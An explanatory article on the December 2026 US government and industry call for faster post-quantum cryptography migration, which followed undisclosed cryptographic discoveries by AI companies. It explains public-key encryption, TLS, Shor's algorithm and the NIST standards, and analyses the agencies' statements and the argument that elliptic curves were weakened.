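# The December 2026 US call for faster post-quantum cryptography migration, and the AI findings behind it

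## How encryption in use today works and what would replace it

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is a family of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attack by both quantum and ordinary computers. It is meant to replace today's public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret, or check a signature, using a public key and a matching private key. Almost every secure connection on the internet depends on these methods. The two most widely used public-key systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, date from 1977 and 1985. A large quantum computer would break both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for successors in 2016.

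A second reason for haste appeared in December 2026. AI companies had told the US government about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography in use, and on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies urged a faster move to PQC. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the new algorithms are all relatively young. The agencies did not say what the companies had found. How much such a discovery matters depends on which part of an encryption system it affects, because the parts do different jobs.

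### Symmetric and public-key encryption

Encryption turns readable data into something that looks random, and a key turns it back. In symmetric encryption, the same key does both. The standard symmetric cipher is AES, which usually uses a key of 128 or 256 bits and is fast enough to encrypt a film while it streams. Its weakness is that both sides need the same key before they can start. A browser connecting to a bank for the first time doesn't share a key with it yet, and someone may be intercepting the only connection they could use to agree on one.

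Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this in 1976. In public-key cryptography, each party has two linked keys, a public key it can share with anyone and a private key it keeps secret. Working out the private key from the public one is possible in principle but impractical. Key establishment uses public-key cryptography to let the parties agree on the secret key that will encrypt their traffic. A digital signature proves who issued a message, a certificate or a piece of software, because only the holder of the private key can make it and anyone with the public key can check it. Both methods are slow compared with AES, so a connection uses them for a fraction of a second at the start and then uses the symmetric cipher for the rest.

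For websites the protocol that arranges all this is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the "s" in "https". Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, its current specification (July 2026), lays out the opening exchange, which engineers call the handshake. When a customer opens a bank's website, it runs like this:

1. The browser sends a fresh random number, a list of the protocol versions and symmetric ciphers it supports, and one or more key shares. A key share is a public value that the browser has just made for this one connection.
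2. The server chooses among the options and replies with a key share of its own. From the two shares both sides compute the same secret, which neither has sent. Everything after this point travels encrypted.
3. The server sends its certificate, a small file that ties a public key to a name, here the bank's web address. A certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key came with the browser or the operating system, has signed it.
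4. The server signs the whole conversation so far with the private key that matches the certificate.
5. The server sends a check value, computed from the conversation and the new secret, and the browser answers with one of its own. Each side now knows that the other holds the same key and saw the same messages.
6. The web page and the customer's password flow back and forth under the symmetric cipher, which also exposes any tampering.

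The signature in step 4 is needed even though the connection is already encrypted. Without it, an attacker between the browser and the bank could run a separate key exchange with each and read everything while passing it along. The signature covers the key shares, so the signature check would fail if an attacker had swapped them. An attacker who can break key establishment can read the traffic, while one who can forge signatures can impersonate the bank.

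### A key exchange in small numbers

Step 2 uses Diffie and Hellman's method. In the notation of *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, July 2026), one side publishes g^x, the other publishes g^y, and both end up with g^(xy).

This example uses two public numbers, the prime 101 and the base 2. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means the result of each multiplication is replaced by its remainder after division by 101.

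- The browser picks a secret number, 9. It computes 2^9 = 512, which leaves remainder 7, and sends 7.
- The server picks a secret number, 13. It computes 2^13 = 8,192, which leaves remainder 11, and sends 11.
- The browser raises the 11 it received to its own secret power: 11^9 leaves remainder 75.
- The server does the same with the 7: 7^13 leaves remainder 75.

Both have computed, in different ways, the remainder when 2^(9 × 13) is divided by 101. That remainder, 75, is their shared secret. The eavesdropper has seen 101, 2, 7 and 11. To find 75, the eavesdropper must find a secret exponent, such as the x for which 2^x leaves remainder 7 when divided by 101. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a materially easier way to find the shared secret.

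Trial and error works with numbers this small. The powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 27, 54, 7, and the ninth is the answer. But the sequence stops rising steadily after 64, so a result close to 7 doesn't show whether the exponent is too high or too low. With a 2,048-bit prime, trial and error is infeasible. The security of the exchange depends on the honest parties having far less work to do than an attacker. They can square repeatedly instead of multiplying one step at a time, so raising a number to a 256-bit power takes them about 500 multiplications at most.

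### RSA and elliptic curves

RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, depends on the difficulty of a different problem, factoring large numbers. In a toy example, the key's owner multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To sign the number 4, the owner computes 4^7, which leaves remainder 16 on division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16^3, which leaves remainder 4 again. The owner uses the two primes to find the 7, choosing it so that 3 × 7 leaves remainder 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can therefore work out the private key, so the number used in place of 33 in a real key, called the modulus, has to be too long to factor, typically 2,048 bits or about 617 digits. In practice the owner computes a hash of the message, which is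 a short fingerprint of fixed length, adds padding and signs the result. TLS 1.3 no longer allows RSA for key establishment, as Rescorla notes, but servers still use it to sign.

Elliptic-curve cryptography keeps Diffie and Hellman's idea but changes the arithmetic. It uses multiples of a point on a curve instead of powers of a number, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. On the toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 17, adding the point (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3). Adding (5, 1) again gives (10, 6), and once more gives (3, 1). The private key is the number of copies of the starting point added together, and the public key is the resulting point. Recovering the private key from the public key is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

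The appeal is size. For factoring, and for Diffie-Hellman with ordinary numbers, mathematicians have found shortcuts that exploit the way whole numbers break up into small primes, and keys have had to grow to thousands of bits to stay ahead. Decades of public research turned up no comparable shortcut for well-chosen curves, so designers settled on 256 bits. Three curves of about that size carry most of the load:

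- P-256, a NIST standard, which internet specifications also call secp256r1.
- Curve25519, which goes by the name X25519 when it establishes keys and Ed25519 when it signs.
- secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin.

A larger NIST curve, P-384, serves systems that want more margin.

### What a security level measures

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength in bits of security, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations. AES with a 128-bit key has 128 bits of security because the best practical attack is to try every key. A 256-bit elliptic curve also has about 128, because the standard attack moves from point to point on the curve until two paths meet, which takes roughly 2^128 steps, the square root of 2^256. RSA needs a modulus of about 3,072 bits to reach the same level, and the common 2,048-bit size provides about 112 bits of security.

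The scale is logarithmic, which makes it easy to misread. A machine that performs 10^18 of the relevant operations every second would need about 11 trillion years to complete an attack at 128 bits. If a new method lowered the level to 100 bits, the attack would take 268 million times fewer operations. That would be a major result in the field, but the machine would still need about 40,000 years. At 80 bits it would need two weeks. A scheme can therefore be weakened and still be far from broken, and a headline claiming either means little unless it gives the number of bits.

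A security level also describes the best published attack, not a proven minimum. No one has proved that factoring or discrete logarithms are hard. They look hard because many experts have tried and failed, and a better algorithm could suddenly lower the security level without any new hardware.

### What a quantum computer would change

All the attacks so far are classical, meaning they run on ordinary computers. A quantum attack needs a large, error-corrected quantum computer, which does not yet exist. Such a machine would be faster only on certain problems whose structure it can exploit, including the ones that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on.

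Peter Shor showed this in 1994. His algorithm rests on the fact that powers of a number, taken modulo another, eventually repeat. To factor the toy RSA modulus 33, take the powers of 5 modulo 33: 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, after which they start again. The cycle has length 10. The value halfway through it, the fifth, is 23. One less is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and one more is 24, which shares the factor 3. Those are the two primes. (Some starting numbers fail, and then one tries another.)

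An ordinary computer can easily do every step in that recipe except find the length of the cycle, which is enormously long for a real key. A quantum computer can hold a superposition of a vast number of exponents and compute the power for all of them in one pass. Measuring at that point would return a single, useless random value, so Shor's algorithm first applies a quantum version of the Fourier transform, the mathematical tool that picks the pitch out of a sound wave. The transform cancels most possible outcomes and leaves those that reveal the length of the cycle. For elliptic curves, the repeating pattern lies in combinations of the starting point and the public key, and finding it gives the private key directly.

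Longer keys do not protect either system. The work Shor's algorithm requires grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so doubling the length of an RSA key makes the attack about eight times harder and slows legitimate signing by about the same factor. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) accordingly counts every key-establishment and signature scheme based on factoring or discrete logarithms, including those using elliptic curves, as at risk from large quantum computers.

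AES is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Its scrambling has no known cycle for Shor's algorithm to find. The remaining threat is a general search method that Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds one key among N in about √N steps. In theory, this halves the security level, from 128 bits to 64 or from 256 to 128. The practical danger is smaller because Grover's steps have to run one after another, so splitting the search among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster. Anyone who is worried can switch to 256-bit keys. The migration therefore concerns steps 1 to 4 of the handshake, and the cipher that encrypts the data can stay.

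### The NIST standards

NIST's public competition drew 82 candidate algorithms. NIST selected four after three rounds of analysis and turned three of them into standards in August 2024. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2024) lists all three standards.

ML-KEM establishes keys. KEM stands for key-encapsulation mechanism, which works a little differently from Diffie-Hellman. The browser generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the server. The server uses it to produce a secret and a ciphertext that wraps the secret, then sends back the ciphertext. The browser unwraps the ciphertext with its private key, and both now have the secret. This takes one message in each direction, so it fits into the first two steps of the TLS handshake without any rearrangement. ML-KEM comes in three strengths, ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024. Its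 security relates to the difficulty of solving certain systems of noisy linear equations.

ML-DSA is the main standard for signatures. SLH-DSA also makes signatures, but its security depends on hash functions alone, which makes it the conservative fallback if the mathematics that ML-KEM and ML-DSA share should fail. All of them run on ordinary computers, and Morgan Stern, who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, says in the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (October 2026) that the new algorithms can frequently run on hardware already in place. They do take up more room on the wire, the signatures above all:

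| Algorithm | Job | Rests on | Public key (bytes) | Reply or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Key establishment | Elliptic curve | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key establishment | Structured lattices | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| Ed25519 | Signature | Elliptic curve | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | Structured lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signature | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

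NIST's standard describes ML-KEM as "presently believed to be secure". RSA, too, is only believed to be secure. The agency plans to re-evaluate the standard every five years, and sooner if someone finds a mathematical weakness. On December 3, 2026, after assessing research results that Anthropic had reported, NIST (2026) wrote that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

PQC is also a sensible response to an attack that involves no quantum computer. ML-KEM does not depend on factoring or discrete logarithms, so a new classical attack on elliptic curves would not automatically work against it. Stebila and colleagues prefer the term "next-generation" to "post-quantum" because people may want different mathematics after a breakthrough in code-breaking, regardless of progress in quantum hardware.

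### Hybrids and cryptographic agility

Schneier worries that moving to a new algorithm means giving up an old one that has survived decades of attack. For key establishment, nobody has to make that choice yet. A hybrid runs both an old and a new algorithm and combines their results, so the connection stays secure as long as either algorithm is unbroken.

Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (August 2026), define three hybrids, of which X25519MLKEM768 is widely deployed. In this hybrid, the browser appends its 32-byte X25519 share to its 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key and sends the 1,216 bytes as a single key share. The server replies with 1,088 bytes of ML-KEM ciphertext and 32 bytes of X25519. Each side then holds two 32-byte secrets, which it joins and feeds into the hash-based function from which TLS derives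 its keys. An attacker who has broken X25519 knows only half of the input, and with a good hash function that doesn't help them work out the keys.

If one of the hybrid's two algorithms is broken, the hybrid is only as strong as the other. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if both algorithms draw their random numbers from the same faulty generator, a leak through one also endangers the other. Both ends of a connection must also support the hybrid, so a new browser connecting to an old server will normally fall back to the elliptic curve alone.

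That fallback is a drawback of a useful property, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system, which engineers call cryptographic agility. In TLS, each algorithm has a number in a list (X25519MLKEM768 is 4588). The browser offers the algorithms it supports, and the server picks one. If the browser has sent a key share of a type that the server cannot use, the server asks for another. Adding an algorithm means adding a number and the code behind it, and withdrawing one means dropping it from the list. TLS is fairly agile, though Rescorla's 2026 edition still had to reword passages that assumed every public-key exchange was a Diffie-Hellman one. A device with its signature check burned into a chip may have no agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judged that the December episode had made agility the real test of readiness, ahead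 of trust in any particular algorithm. That seems right, because nobody can promise the replacements will last as long as RSA has.

### Why secrecy is more urgent than signatures

Someone who taps a line today can store both key shares and all the encrypted data that follows. If an attack on the key exchange becomes possible in ten years, they can use the stored key shares to recover the secret and decrypt the data. This practice is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and it is older than the idea of a quantum computer. American intelligence recorded encrypted Soviet messages during and after the Second World War and read many of them years later. According to the NSA's December release, as Schneier quotes it, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

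Forward secrecy, a property of TLS 1.3's public-key exchanges, does not protect recorded traffic from an attacker who can solve the underlying mathematical problem. TLS 1.3 makes new secrets for these exchanges, so a thief who steals the bank's long-term private key next year cannot use it to read this year's traffic. But an attacker who can solve the problem needs only the recording, though they must solve it again for each connection.

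Data that must stay secret therefore needs new encryption before an attack becomes practical, because switching later won't protect anything already recorded. Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, a hospital needs 5 years to change its systems, and an attack becomes practical in 15. Records that the hospital sends today will be exposed for the last 5 of their 20 years, and those it sends just before it finishes migrating for the last 10.

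Unlike encryption, the signature in a web connection only has to be secure when it is checked. The browser checks the bank's signature during the handshake to confirm that it is connected to the bank at that moment. Someone who learns to forge that signature in 2036 cannot impersonate the bank in a conversation that ended in 2026. Stebila and colleagues leave authentication out of their hybrid design because a later attack can decrypt an old session but cannot retroactively break its authentication. For ordinary web connections, new signatures therefore need to be in place by the time forging becomes possible, and there is no benefit to having them earlier.

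The problem is signatures that stay trusted for a long time. A car or a power-station controller may accept any software update with a valid signature, which it checks using a public key the manufacturer installed 15 years earlier. The root certificates of certificate authorities often stay valid for decades. Once forging becomes possible, an attacker can sign malicious updates that such a device will accept, or produce a backdated contract. The NSA calls this "Trust Now, Forge Later". Nothing leaks in the meantime, but the owners have to replace those keys before forging becomes possible, and some of the keys are in equipment that no one can update remotely.

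The time available to migrate depends on the kind of attack. Outsiders can at least roughly track progress toward large quantum computers through published results and company spending. A classical method for breaking 256-bit elliptic curves would come without that warning. If it were cheap enough to run on rented machines, whoever obtained it could start forging signatures the same week, and a forged signature might be the first public sign that the method existed.

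## What the US agencies and the eight companies said

On December 2, 2026, three US government agencies published three documents urging a faster move to PQC, and that evening eight technology companies published a fourth in support. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and sets security rules for National Security Systems (NSS), the government systems that handle classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) advises the president on cyber policy.

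| Document | Issued by | Main readers | Core message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | ONCD, NSA and CISA | The public and industry | AI discoveries affect some cryptography in use. There is no "immediate and widespread threat", but upgrades should come quickly. |
| Press release | NSA | Owners, operators and vendors of NSS | The discoveries, alongside quantum computing, are a "significant threat". Speed up the transition immediately. |
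| Advisory, "Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum" | NSA | The people who run and supply the same systems | Six steps, starting with an inventory |
| Company statement | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | Organisations everywhere | Support for the government's guidance and for NIST's standards |

### The order of events

The NSA had published its press release by early afternoon. The technology news site Slashdot posted a summary, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), at 1:00 pm Eastern time. Just after 2:00 pm, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda quoted from all three government documents in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). The NSA seems to have had the advisory ready a day earlier, since the file's web address contains the date December 1.

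Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded within hours, pointing organisations to its own migration timelines under a headline advising "urgent action". The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users, Otto reported that afternoon.

The eight companies followed with a statement on social media late on Wednesday, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic and OpenAI both date the statement December 2 on their own sites, and Anthropic last edited its copy at 10:17 pm Eastern time. Most coverage is therefore dated December 3, and some of it also places the statement on that day. *AI and tech giants endorse US push for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026), from the Indian news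 agency IANS, reports that the companies backed the call "on Thursday". That was correct in Delhi, where 10:17 pm Eastern time is 8:47 the next morning.

Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, wrote on December 4 that nine companies had backed the move. The pages of Anthropic and OpenAI listed eight on December 3, and so did Alspach (2026), in *Tech Giants Back Push To 'Accelerate' Post-Quantum Encryption Shift*. Eddy's article has a topic tag for CrowdStrike, a security company that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI listed, but the tag is not evidence that CrowdStrike signed. A company could have added its name later, but eight is the number to use until a signatory confirms that.

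### What "Super Intelligence" means

The agencies attribute the discoveries to "SI" companies. SI stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's official name for all AI since an executive order of September 29, 2026. The order directed federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

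The change is recent, and the older term still appears on the NSA's website. The agency used "Artificial Intelligence" in an advisory of September 8, listed in its *News & Highlights*. An older menu on its *Press Releases & Statements* page includes an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which is named the Super Intelligence Security Center in the menus of December 2.

The agencies use "frontier SI company" to mean a company that develops the most advanced AI models. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything, and the agencies don't claim that these companies' models meet that definition. Some journalists changed "SI" back to "AI". *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), for example, replaces the NSA's "Frontier SI companies" with "Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies".

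### The joint statement

The joint statement is a policy document, much of it about American leadership in technology, and its technical argument is short. The NSA, CISA and ONCD say that the latest AI models have solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. They say this ability has "real implications" for public-key cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve efficiently. The agencies also report that American AI companies recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use.

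After consulting the companies, the agencies judge that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still want industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously" because AI is developing so fast.

The rest of the joint statement is about who should do the work. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412 in June to speed up the federal transition. The agencies write that the administration has since accelerated that effort further and is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers and manufacturers, and the operators of critical infrastructure. They add that companies in finance, energy, healthcare and other critical sectors have a responsibility to provide secure services. The statement gives those companies a reason to put PQC on a board's agenda, while the advisory covers the settings their engineers would need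 to change.

### The press release and the "significant threat"

The NSA (2026) wrote its press release for the people who own, operate or supply NSS. The agency told them to speed up their migration "immediately" and warned that delay exposes sensitive information, raises costs and disrupts critical missions. It said the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

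Readers soon compared that sentence with the one in the joint statement. *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes people on X citing the milder wording to push back against Cloudflare's chief executive, who was calling the matter urgent. Oreskovic also found it confusing that the agencies denied an immediate and widespread threat in the same statement that disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use.

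The sentences are compatible, although the agencies could have made that much clearer. A discovery can weaken an algorithm without making an attack practical. The agencies' phrase "immediate and widespread" also excludes only the combination of the two. An attack that cost a fortune for each key could be an immediate danger to an embassy but not to an online shop. An attack that needed several more years of work could become widespread without being immediate. Valsorda suggests the first kind as a possible reading, with an attack that is barely practical today, that few organisations could afford and that might get cheaper. The agencies do not say whether they are denying that the danger is immediate, that it is widespread, or both.

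The two sentences also differ in scope. In the joint statement, the agencies assess only recent AI advances, and they call the assessment "current", which leaves room to revise it. In the press release, the NSA uses "significant threat" for the AI discoveries and the danger from quantum computers combined, so the phrase should not be quoted as the government's assessment of the discoveries alone.

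Much of the remaining difference between the joint statement and the press release comes from their different readers. Valsorda thinks the agencies meant the joint statement for the general public, who had no reason to panic. The press release went to a group with unusually long-lived secrets and unusually capable enemies. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, gives the example of people responsible for an intelligence agency's communications or a military command system, who may have to keep equipment running for decades. An attack that becomes practical in 2040 is already a problem for the equipment they are buying now. A person checking a bank balance has much less at stake in such an attack, although the same algorithms may protect both.

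Even so, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who has worked on cryptography, called the warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). He was fairly surprised to see it come from the NSA.

### What the advisory tells operators to do

In the advisory the NSA breaks the transition into six steps:

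1. **Make an inventory.** Operators record which algorithms each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates. They look especially for algorithms missing from both the NSA's current list of approved algorithms for NSS and the list before it. The NSA gives examples, which others have since searched for clues about the discoveries.
2. **Move TLS services to version 1.3.** They also switch to approved settings, so that a connection can no longer fall back to a weaker option.
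3. **Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.** A root of trust is the key or component that a system accepts without further proof and uses to check everything else.
4. **Replace certificates and code signing.** Websites, devices and software need new signatures that lead back to the new roots.
5. **Update software and firmware.** Firmware is the low-level software inside a device. Old versions may have no code for the new algorithms.
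6. **Triage what cannot be upgraded.** Operators decide what to do with each remaining system and monitor their networks for weak cryptography still in use.

An administrator can change a server's TLS settings in an afternoon if the software already supports the new ones, but other steps must be done in order. In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton points out that nobody can issue the new certificates in step 4 before setting up the authorities in step 3. Dalton, whose think tank has long argued for the transition, estimates that the whole list will take months to years, which he finds hard to reconcile with the word "immediate" in the headline. He also notes that agencies should already have begun their inventories, because the June executive order and a directive from the Office of Management and Budget required action before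 the NSA did.

The NSA condenses the same work into three steps in its press release: inventory, assess risk, then triage and implement. The release does not explain how to assess the risk. The order would mostly depend on how long each system's data must stay secret and whether anyone can update the system. A link that carries intelligence reports and a satellite with a signature check that no one can change after launch would both come near the top. A public weather page could wait. Valsorda would start with key exchange everywhere, because recorded traffic is already at risk, but he now considers signatures urgent too.

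The NSA allows some interim measures for systems that cannot adopt PQC at once. Operators updating their infrastructure should check that its roots use at least 3,072-bit RSA or the NIST elliptic curve P-384. A footnote permits 2,048-bit RSA where older equipment needs it. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and P-384, so these measures are stopgaps, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also describes them that way.

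The NSA now allows operators who need hybrid key exchange to configure it according to an internet standard, RFC 10024, although it previously advised against hybrids. Valsorda reads the change as permission to use X25519MLKEM768, the widely deployed combination of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, and as a sign of how much of a hurry the NSA is in. The change is at least practical, since operators can turn on a hybrid that browsers and servers already support instead of waiting for equipment that runs ML-KEM alone.

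### Firmware and purchasing

The NSA devotes much of its press release to equipment that operators cannot easily fix later. Many devices check the signature on their firmware each time they start. That check often begins with a hardware root of trust, a key or piece of code that the manufacturer builds into a chip. If the check uses RSA or an elliptic curve, a software update may not be able to change it.

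Keenan Skelly, the chief executive of the security company Divergent Labs, singled out this part of the guidance in comments that gHale published. Skelly gave ordinary devices as examples, such as laptops, routers, firewalls and front-door badge readers. Owners will have to replace the devices whose cryptography cannot be changed, and most have not budgeted for it. Skelly would ask every supplier in writing for its post-quantum plans and treat the lack of a plan as an answer.

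Acting at the time of purchase therefore costs least. The NSA tells readers to require CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for NSS, in their contracts and to favour products that have passed the appropriate validation. Otto notes that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027 in any case. That gave buyers 30 days from the advisory. They may have few products to choose from. Dalton reports that, as of September, only 16 PQC implementations had certification under FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules.

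The NSA also asks for new equipment to have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, which cryptographic agility requires in a physical device. This can be difficult for small hardware because post-quantum signatures are much longer than older ones, so a controller with just enough memory to check the old kind may be unable to check the new kind.

The NSA wants a transition plan for equipment already in the field that includes replacement where necessary. It also wants operators to track their vulnerable systems and report them as existing rules require.

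### What the companies added

In a two-sentence statement, the companies "strongly support" the government's guidance, which they describe as urging organisations to move to the algorithms in NIST's standards as soon as possible. They also promise to help organisations and governments make the change across the internet. They do not mention AI or any discovery.

The wording is broader than the NSA's. Valsorda explains that CNSA 2.0 requires operators of national security systems to use the largest versions of the new algorithms, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. NIST's standards also include smaller versions, such as the ML-KEM-768 used in the common hybrid, so a business that follows the companies' advice does not have to meet military requirements. The companies link to CISA's copy of the joint statement, so the document they formally endorse is the one with the milder assessment of the threat.

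The choice of signatories matters more than the text because these companies can move much of the web to post-quantum cryptography without waiting for each website's owner to act. A post-quantum connection needs support at both ends, and the signatories control one end or the other of many connections. Apple, Google and Microsoft make browsers and operating systems. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out the servers that many websites run on, and Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the rest. The companies can do far less about hospitals' medical devices or factories' controllers.

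The most direct statement came from Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the eight companies. He wrote on X that the company had been "briefed on something", that it was "a big deal", and that the details would have to wait. When someone asked which systems were at risk, Prince replied "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", as quoted by Oreskovic. That covers nearly all the older public-key cryptography on the internet.

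Prince's posts are evidence that at least one signatory knew something the public did not, but they are weaker evidence of what it was. "Assume" is advice to be cautious, and anyone worried about quantum computers would name the same two families. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that some of the companies may have seen information that others had not, and that the whole industry should pay attention if organisations of this calibre were so concerned. His inference is reasonable, but everyone else still has to rely on the judgement of people who cannot yet explain it.

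### The case for starting now

The agencies' strongest argument is that replacing cryptography takes years, so an organisation that waits for proof of an attack will still be using the old algorithms when the proof arrives. This argument does not depend on what the AI companies found.

No one can take back traffic that an adversary has already recorded, so each month on an old key exchange gives the adversary another month of messages to record. A new discovery makes this worse even if it is far from practical, because it may bring forward the date when the adversary can read them.

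Purchases create a similar problem. Suppose a navy buys a radio in 2027 and plans to use it for 20 years. If the radio's root of trust is fixed in hardware and relies on an elliptic curve, the navy is relying on nobody breaking that curve before 2047. It can avoid this risk by specifying a different chip in the contract, but once the radio is built, the only remedy may be to replace it.

Another reason in the joint statement is that the agencies expect cybercriminals and foreign adversaries to gain the same AI capabilities, whose widespread use they call "inevitable". A company that keeps its discovery secret and restricts the model that made it still cannot stop a rival from training a comparable model and asking it the same question. Secrecy may allow more time for the migration, but nobody knows how much.

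Organisations also risk more by waiting than by starting early. If the discoveries turn out to be minor, those that start early will have done sooner what they had to do anyway. If the discoveries are serious, they will have protected data that others lose for good. Hurst, who is less sure than Valsorda that the advisory points to a new attack, concludes that people don't need to settle that question to know what to do. Dalton similarly says the remedies are the same however alarming the disclosure is.

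That argument is a persuasive reason to begin, but a weaker reason to rush every stage. Dalton distinguishes between "immediately begin" and "immediately finish". Starting now means budgeting for the work, pressing suppliers and making the inventory. Dalton thinks forcing new algorithms onto infrastructure that cannot handle them would almost certainly cause outages. If a botched certificate change cuts a hospital off from its records, the migration has caused harm while trying to prevent harm that might never have happened.

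The general case for faster migration also doesn't explain the date. Migration was slow, adversaries were recording traffic and chips were hard to update long before December 2. The NSA had already chosen the algorithms in the advisory. As Skelly observes, "The guidance isn't new. What's new is the clock." Only the undisclosed discoveries can account for the new pace, and they are the part of the argument that outsiders cannot check.

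### What the agencies and companies left out

An operator trying to decide how fast to move would want five facts that the official account does not supply:

- **Which algorithms the discoveries affect.** The agencies refer only to "some" cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin stress that the NSA does not describe the algorithms on its inventory list as broken or weakened. None of them has the NSA's approval for NSS today.
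- **Who made the discoveries.** The agencies write of companies in the plural and name none. Anthropic had published theoretical attacks on lattice problems days earlier, but Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the warning referred to that work, and the NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. A signature on the companies' statement does not show that the signatory found anything.
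- **How the attack works.** The NSA mentions the discoveries alongside quantum computing without explaining whether they would run on ordinary computers. Only a classical attack could be used with today's machines.
- **What the attack costs.** There is no price, running time or security level in bits, so an operator cannot tell a loss of margin from a practical break.
- **A new deadline.** The NSA asks for immediate acceleration, the joint statement for an expeditious upgrade, and the companies for migration as soon as possible. None of these is a date. The January 1 rule for purchases was already in place, so an operator with a migration plan for 2030 has official encouragement to finish earlier but no new year to aim for.

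## The argument that 256-bit elliptic curves have been weakened

The most detailed public guess at what the AI companies had found appeared on the afternoon of the warning. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the Go programming language, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, points out that the NSA had published no such claim. Valsorda was working from the same documents as everyone else, and calls the post hastily drafted. Its argument is based on the NSA telling operators to look for certain curves, letting them keep RSA and a larger curve for now, and crediting the discoveries to AI companies without mentioning any progress in quantum hardware. Some of these points support the conclusion much more strongly than others.

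### The list of algorithms to look for

The main evidence is one sentence in the advisory's instructions for making an inventory. The NSA tells operators to check particularly for algorithms that appear neither in CNSA 2.0 nor in its predecessor, CNSA 1.0, which dates from 2015. It gives these examples:

- DSA, an old signature scheme that uses ordinary numbers instead of curves.
- Elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521, whether for key exchange or for ECDSA, the usual signature scheme on NIST's curves.
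- EdDSA, a newer family of elliptic-curve signatures that includes Ed25519.
- Deprecated Diffie-Hellman groups, meaning outdated settings for the key exchange with ordinary numbers.
- Pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves with an extra operation on pairs of points. Some systems use it to merge thousands of signatures into one.

The NSA's wording covers P-256 without naming it, because P-256 is an elliptic curve other than P-384 or P-521. It covers X25519 for the same reason, and Ed25519 because it is a form of EdDSA. Up to this point, Valsorda is only reporting what the NSA wrote.

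The next step in the argument is the claim that the NSA listed these curves because someone can now attack them. The wording allows that reading but doesn't state it. The sentence is explicitly about unapproved algorithms, and P-256 had been off the NSA's approved list for a decade.

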